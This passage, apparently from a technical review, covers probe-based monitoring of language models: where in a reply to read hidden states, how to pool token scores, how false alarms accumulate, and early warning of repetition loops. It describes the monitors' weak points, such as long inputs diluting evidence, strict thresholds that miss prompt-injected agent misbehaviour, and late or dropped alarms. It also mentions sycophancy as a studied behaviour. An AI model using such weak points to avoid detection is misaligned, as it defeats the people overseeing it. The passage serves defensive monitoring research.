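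Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* that a change in hidden states may have little to do with a task. They adapted prompts to improve how Gemma 2 2B labels online comments, then compared the effect with that of padding of the same length. The padding also moved the hidden states substantially, but it made the labels worse. Adding the average shift produced by a successful prompt to the model's ordinary hidden state worked no better than adding a shift of the same size in a random direction.

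The differences for individual comments did contain most of the information behind the model's decisions. Copying them from one adapted prompt to another at a late layer closed 83 to 92 percent of the gap between the output probabilities, depending on the pair of methods. A prompt's trace could therefore shrink a lot without affecting a decision, or it could lose a small part that the decision depends on and still be large overall. We can't tell from the exponent of 0.6 which happens to a refusal.

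### Can dilution explain a fast drop?

For a short prompt, uniform dilution is fast enough to explain some declines. In the film-review experiment described earlier, newly trained probes were 87.4 percent accurate at position zero. If the prompt has 30 tokens, the noise stays constant, and the gap between positive and negative reviews shrinks in proportion to the prompt's share of attention, accuracy should be 83.7 percent at token 5, 80.5 percent at token 10 and 75.4 percent at token 20. The measured values were 83.5, 79.2 and 75.4 percent.

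The match is close, but we chose 30 tokens to fit the last value, and many smooth curves would fit three points about as well. With a 100-token prompt, the same calculation gives 83 percent at token 20, well above the measured accuracy. Comparing reviews of different lengths would be a better test. If dilution is the cause, doubling the prompt's length should double the number of tokens before accuracy falls to a given level.

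Drops within one to five tokens of a long prompt are too fast. One further token lowers the share of a 100-token prompt by 1 percentage point, so dilution can't explain why the refusal projection collapsed at the first generated token in some reasoning models. Nor does it easily explain the largest drop that Roy and colleagues found on trivia questions, from an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.580 over four tokens. Under the same assumptions, the gap would have to halve, which would require a prompt of only about four tokens. (That drop may also have been chance.)

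We can't extend the fitted power law back far enough to support a faster loss between tokens 1 and 5. Although t^(−0.6) falls by 62 percent over that range, the first window averages 16 tokens, so Xiang's data don't show what happens within it. The uniform formula is also nearly flat while t is much smaller than P.

Attention can still change abruptly at the start of a reply. The last formatting token and the first word of the reply produce different attention scores, so a head may attend to the request from one and to recent words from the other. This shift could happen in a single step, however long the prompt was. To distinguish it from dilution, researchers could place neutral text before a fixed request. With 900 tokens of neutral text before a 100-token request, evenly spread attention would give the request a 10 percent share at position zero and about 9 percent after 100 tokens of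 reply. If dilution were the cause, the signal would then start weaker but fade much less, while a shift in what the heads attend to could still cause a sudden drop.

Dilution also doesn't easily explain why some signals return. After a 2,000-token thinking trace, a 100-token request would receive less than 5 percent of attention if attention were uniform, its lowest share so far. Yet Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliant replies separate again at this point. The model may be reading its decision from the trace by then. But Weng and colleagues found a similar recovery for the harmfulness of the request, and inserted header tokens can recover a judgment about harmful text hundreds of tokens into a reply. A small share of attention is evidently enough at tokens where the model needs the information.

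## Where should a monitor sample?

The best place to sample depends on what the operator wants to know. Position zero suits predicting what the model is about to do, since refusals and abstentions are often already readable there. Researchers have tested position-zero readings many times as forecasts, but less often as alarms with a fixed threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) combined hidden states with the visible text to predict refusals before the response. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72 percent of refusals at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms.

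To catch a false claim later in the reply, a monitor has to read each name, date or other detail as the model writes it, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). When a reply turns harmful midway, a monitor gets a much clearer reading from an inserted assistant header than from ordinary tokens. Researchers have tested this on stored replies and live jailbreaks.

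Sampling at the end of the thinking trace might catch a model that drops its refusal at the last moment. This is an inference, because Yin and colleagues measured such a drop but did not test an alarm on it. The refusal score should also be low there for a harmless request, so the monitor would need a second reading, such as whether the request is harmful, before raising an alarm.

### Combining many readings

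A monitor that reads many tokens has to combine their scores into one, which is called pooling. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, and bad replies score 2 points higher than good ones on each of the first ten tokens but no higher on the rest. Averaged over the whole reply, the gap is 2 × 10/500 = 0.04. If each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the two groups are about 0.9 standard deviations apart. If we average only the first ten tokens, the gap is still 2 and the standard deviation is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the groups are about 6.3 standard deviations apart.

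The result reverses if the evidence is spread thinly over the whole reply. The table compares the first case with one where every token has a gap of 0.2.

| Pooling method | AUROC, gap of 2 in ten tokens | AUROC, gap of 0.2 in all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 500 tokens | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| Highest of all 500 scores | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Average of the first ten tokens | over 0.999 | 0.67 |
| Weighted average, first ten count ten times as much | over 0.999 | 0.98 |

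Taking the highest score doesn't require knowing where the evidence is, but any of the 490 uninformative tokens could score high by chance. The weighted average does well in both cases. Attention pooling learns such weights from the hidden states, so it can also find evidence whose position varies. Correlated scores would reduce the benefit of averaging.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that the best place to sample depends on the task, in this case using Llama-3.1-8B. For detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence can be anywhere, averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.774 on new data, attention pooling gave 0.755, and probes on the last token alone gave about 0.69. For sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the probes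 that used averages did worst. The replies followed a template, and an agreement usually differed from a correction only in the last word. Attention pooling was competitive on both tasks. In one sycophantic reply, it put 38 percent of its weight on the answer word.

### Pooling over very long inputs

Learned weights can still fail when the text is much longer than the training examples. If the 500-token reply grows to a million tokens and each of the first ten tokens still counts ten times as much as each later one, the groups are only 0.2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.56.

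Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered this problem in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short requests, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long requests averaged over 900,000 tokens. They also used short requests to choose each probe's threshold, penalising a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

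| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long requests | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, then switched to highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Trained and used with highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
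| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores misses nearly every long attack, although the same probe misses only 14 percent of short ones. In the paper's results, attention pooling also fails by missing attacks, although the text describes the problem as too many alarms on long inputs. Taking the highest score finds the attacks but produces many more false alarms, as we'd expect when any of a million tokens can score high.

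The method in the last row averages over each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. This removes some noise without letting the rest of the text dilute the evidence. On long requests, it did about as well as the attention probe trained on them, which took 22 times as much compute to train.

Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs, so applying their result to a long reply is an inference. The arithmetic is the same, though, and a ten-token window is also about as long as a typical false claim. Their work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini, which is some evidence that hidden-state monitoring works beyond small open-weight models.

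### How false alarms add up

Every check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate p, the rate for the whole reply is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 percent, the rate for a reply is 9.5 percent over 100 independent checks and 39 percent over 500. To keep the rate at 1 percent over 100 checks, p would have to be about 0.01 percent.

False alarms tend to cluster. If an unusual but harmless topic raises the score at one token, it will probably raise it at the next token too, so several false alarms fall on one reply instead of being spread across several. Suppose the 100 checks form ten groups, and the ten scores within each group are always identical. The reply then has only ten separate chances to trigger an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is about 1 percent. If all 100 scores were identical, the rate would be 0.1 percent. Gao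 gives the general limits for n checks that each have a false-alarm rate of p. The rate for the whole reply lies between p and np, or between 0.1 and 10 percent in this example.

An operator therefore can't use a monitor's error rate per token to work out how many replies it will interrupt. It is better to run the monitor on complete harmless replies, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold from those scores. Each reply counts as one example, however many tokens it contains. If a share α of all harmless replies score above a given threshold, the chance that none of m independent replies do is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, (0.95)ᵐ must be at most 0.05, which requires 59 replies. A limit of 1 percent requires 299, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995.

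Gao also shows that a probe with a high AUROC can miss every bad case at a strict threshold. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool output containing malicious instructions inserted for the test, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The test ran each case ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. AUROC takes into account every comparison between a good and a bad example, while a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring good examples. If those score above all the bad examples, the monitor can't catch anything without exceeding its false-alarm limit.

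Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new cases. Two other monitors were set to allow a 10 percent false alarm rate, but their rates on the test set were 19 and 20 percent. The detection rates are uncertain because the test set had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

### Checking names and dates

Obeso and colleagues had language models write long factual replies, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. They trained linear probes on a layer near the end of the model to predict these labels. Each detail's score was the highest among its tokens, because the evidence of an error may appear at only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong.

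| Method | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | False details caught at 10% false alarms, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token | 0.742 | 0.712 | 29% / 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 27% / 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 59% / 65% |
| Probe with adapted layers | 0.894 | 0.905 | 68% / 72% |

For the last row, the researchers also trained small additions to the layers below the probe. The linear probes' large lead over entropy suggests that hidden states contain information about false details that the model's output confidence lacks. On short trivia answers, however, entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe in the smaller model, 0.938 to 0.918.

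Probes with adapted layers also worked on replies written by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's replies. They must therefore detect something other than the writing model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the reply and information stored in the reading model. This helps a monitor because that conflict could remain readable after the writing model has become confident in its false claim.

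A 10 percent false-alarm rate per detail is high for a long reply. If a reply contains 20 true details and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 88 percent. Highlighting doubtful details for the user may be reasonable at this rate, but stopping the reply at the first alarm would not be.

Obeso and colleagues tried the second option on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token scored above the threshold, they stopped the model and replaced its answer with an abstention. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. The monitor raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

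Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling method found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details.

### Warning before a failure starts

A probe that identifies a false name on the name's last token gets full credit in this test, even though the model has already written the name. This is acceptable for marking errors but not for preventing them. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called PREWARN that measures when alarms occur relative to the onset, the first token of the failure.

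PREWARN first sets the monitor's threshold on validation data to meet a chosen false-alarm budget, such as 5 percent of healthy replies. It then runs the monitor with that threshold on new replies and checks whether the monitor classified each whole reply correctly, whether it raised an alarm at all, and whether its first alarm came before the onset.

They applied the test to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. Three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. The prompts were mostly on mathematics, code, instruction following and medicine. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every test reply that reached the limit. Loops occurred in 3 to 9 percent of the main test replies.

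The linear probes were trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. Some probes read the model's ordinary hidden states. Others used adapted layers, which require running the reply through part of the model a second time. The table shows the results with a 5 percent budget.

| Model | Probe | AUROC | First alarm before the onset | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
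|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Ordinary | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus-8B | Adapted | 0.998 | 72% | 25% | 232 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapted | 0.995 | 58% | 34% | 182 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral-7B | Adapted | 0.995 | 39% | 17% | 44 tokens after |

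All six probes have nearly perfect AUROCs, but in Mistral most alarms come too late to prevent the loop. Even a rule that only checks whether a reply has reached the length limit gets an AUROC of at least 0.999, but it can never give a warning.

The researchers altered one probe's scores to show how little AUROC depends on timing. With a 1 percent budget, the probe's first alarm came before the onset in 24 percent of the loops it detected. Shuffling the scores within each reply raised that share to 96 percent, and keeping only the highest score in each reply lowered it to 1 percent. The AUROC was 0.9998 in all three cases because it depended only on each reply's highest score.

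Developers who choose a probe by AUROC may not get the one that flags the most tokens before the onset. Across 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus, the ranking by AUROC only weakly matched the ranking by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged (a rank correlation of 0.33). Ranking the probes by that share on validation data predicted the test ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.94.

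In Apertus and Llama, the ordinary probes flagged tokens about three times as often in the last 256 tokens before a loop began as they did earlier in the same replies. This signal therefore grows during generation, which is another reason not to rely on position zero alone. Part of the growth may come from reply length. Loops typically began after most healthy replies had ended, so a probe could learn to associate length with risk. Simple measures of repetition and output confidence gave little more warning than random alarms. The model's confidence rose only after it had started repeating itself.

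The timing of the warnings depends heavily on the budget. With a 1 percent budget, the median first alarm came after the onset for every probe in all three models, by 38 tokens for the ordinary Apertus probe and 250 for the ordinary Llama probe. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row did not make the alarms come earlier, even with the threshold lowered to use the same budget.

The ordinary probes also gave less warning on two types of prompt missing from their training data, competitive programming and medical reasoning. Only 20 percent of Llama's first alarms and 12 percent of Mistral's came before the onset. The false alarm rate on these prompts fell below 1 percent, so the threshold was stricter than it needed to be to stay within the 5 percent limit, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the warnings. The adapted probes had a smaller drop in warning on these prompts.

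How late an alarm seems also depends on where researchers place the onset. De Negri and colleagues put it at the start of the first cycle, before any text has been repeated, so an alarm 44 tokens later could still come before the first visible repetition if the cycle is long enough. They didn't test whether stopping or steering the model after an alarm prevents the loop. The protocol could apply to harmful content or false claims, but their results cover only repetition.

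### Predicting which tokens to read

Researchers usually find the best position by training probes at many layers and tokens, which requires labelled examples. Dimofte and colleagues tested a label-free way to choose positions. It uses a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a hidden state would affect the final layer on average. This lets them convert a hidden state from the middle of the model into probabilities for output words. They then add up the probabilities of words related to the information they want, such as "left", "right" and their translations. The logarithm of this sum is the position's "loudness".

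In the maze experiment described earlier, loudness predicted where a probe could read the agent's next move. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions had a balanced accuracy of 75 percent on the 20 loudest tokens of each thinking trace and 66 percent on random ones. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 43 and 35 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The relationship remained after the researchers removed direction words and the two tokens on either side of each one, so it does not come only from places where the model writes words like "left". The loudness of words about the maze's layout did not predict how readable the move was.

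Sampling at the ends of sentences is simpler, and it worked almost as well as sampling at the loudest tokens when the probe was trained for it. With one reading per sentence, a linear probe trained and tested on punctuation was 58 percent accurate, compared with 61 percent for one trained and tested on the loudest tokens. The method helped more with choosing tokens than with choosing a layer, where it was not clearly better than picking a middle one.

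To use loudness, a live monitor would have to decide at each token whether that token was loud enough to read, because it couldn't rank all the tokens in a finished trace as the experiment did. For refusal, the word list could include "sorry" and "cannot", but the researchers tested only navigation, in one environment. Words like these are also likely to be loudest just before the model writes them, which may be too late for an early warning.

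### What operators can choose, and what it costs

Software for serving language models to many users doesn't usually give probes access to hidden states. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does. The operator chooses the layer and whether the probe reads the full hidden state, only the output of attention, or only the output of the small per-position network. The probe can read at the last prompt token, the first generated token, a range of tokens, or every generated token. The operator can also set a stride so that the probe reads only, for example, every second or every tenth token.

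| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at position zero | A single check, before any output | Misses problems that start later |
| Every generated token | Can catch a problem when it appears | More computation and more chances for a false alarm |
| Every tenth token | A tenth of the readings | May delay an alarm by nine tokens or miss a brief signal |
| Inline probe | Can stop the reply | The model waits for the probe |
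| Asynchronous probe | Generation continues without waiting | Can only observe and report |
| Time limit on an inline probe | Limits the wait | The operator must choose whether to continue or stop when time runs out |

Sampling at a fixed stride saves the most when a signal lasts for many tokens, as with harmful content or a coming loop. It works poorly for false names because, if only one token in a name carries the evidence, reading every second token will miss it about half the time.

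Khatri measured how much time probes add when GPT-2 runs on a laptop processor. A small neural-network probe took about 0.16 milliseconds per reading, so eight readings added 1.28 milliseconds, or about 2.7 percent, to the time needed to generate each token. Graphics processors generate tokens much faster, so the same probe time would be a larger share of each step, but Khatri has not measured this.

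An asynchronous probe can fall behind the model. A deliberately slow probe took 100 milliseconds per reading, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. Depending on the setting, the library either discarded roughly half the readings or slowed generation from about 21 to 10 tokens per second. Discarding readings may be fine for collecting statistics, but it could cause a safety monitor to miss an important one.

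Servers that process several requests together create further delays. In vLLM, a widely used serving system, the model writes at least one more token after an inline probe triggers a stop. If the server pauses for a probe with a time limit, every request in the batch is delayed.

Two of the sampling points suggested above would need extra work. The library's position settings cover tokens in the prompt and reply, so sampling at an inserted header would require separate code to add the header temporarily and run the model on it. The end of a thinking trace has no fixed position, so the operator would have to capture every generated token until the trace ended.

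Sending only uncertain cases to a stronger classifier limits the extra computation. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 percent of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Doing this during a reply would mean either pausing generation while the second model classifies the text or letting the reply continue in the meantime.
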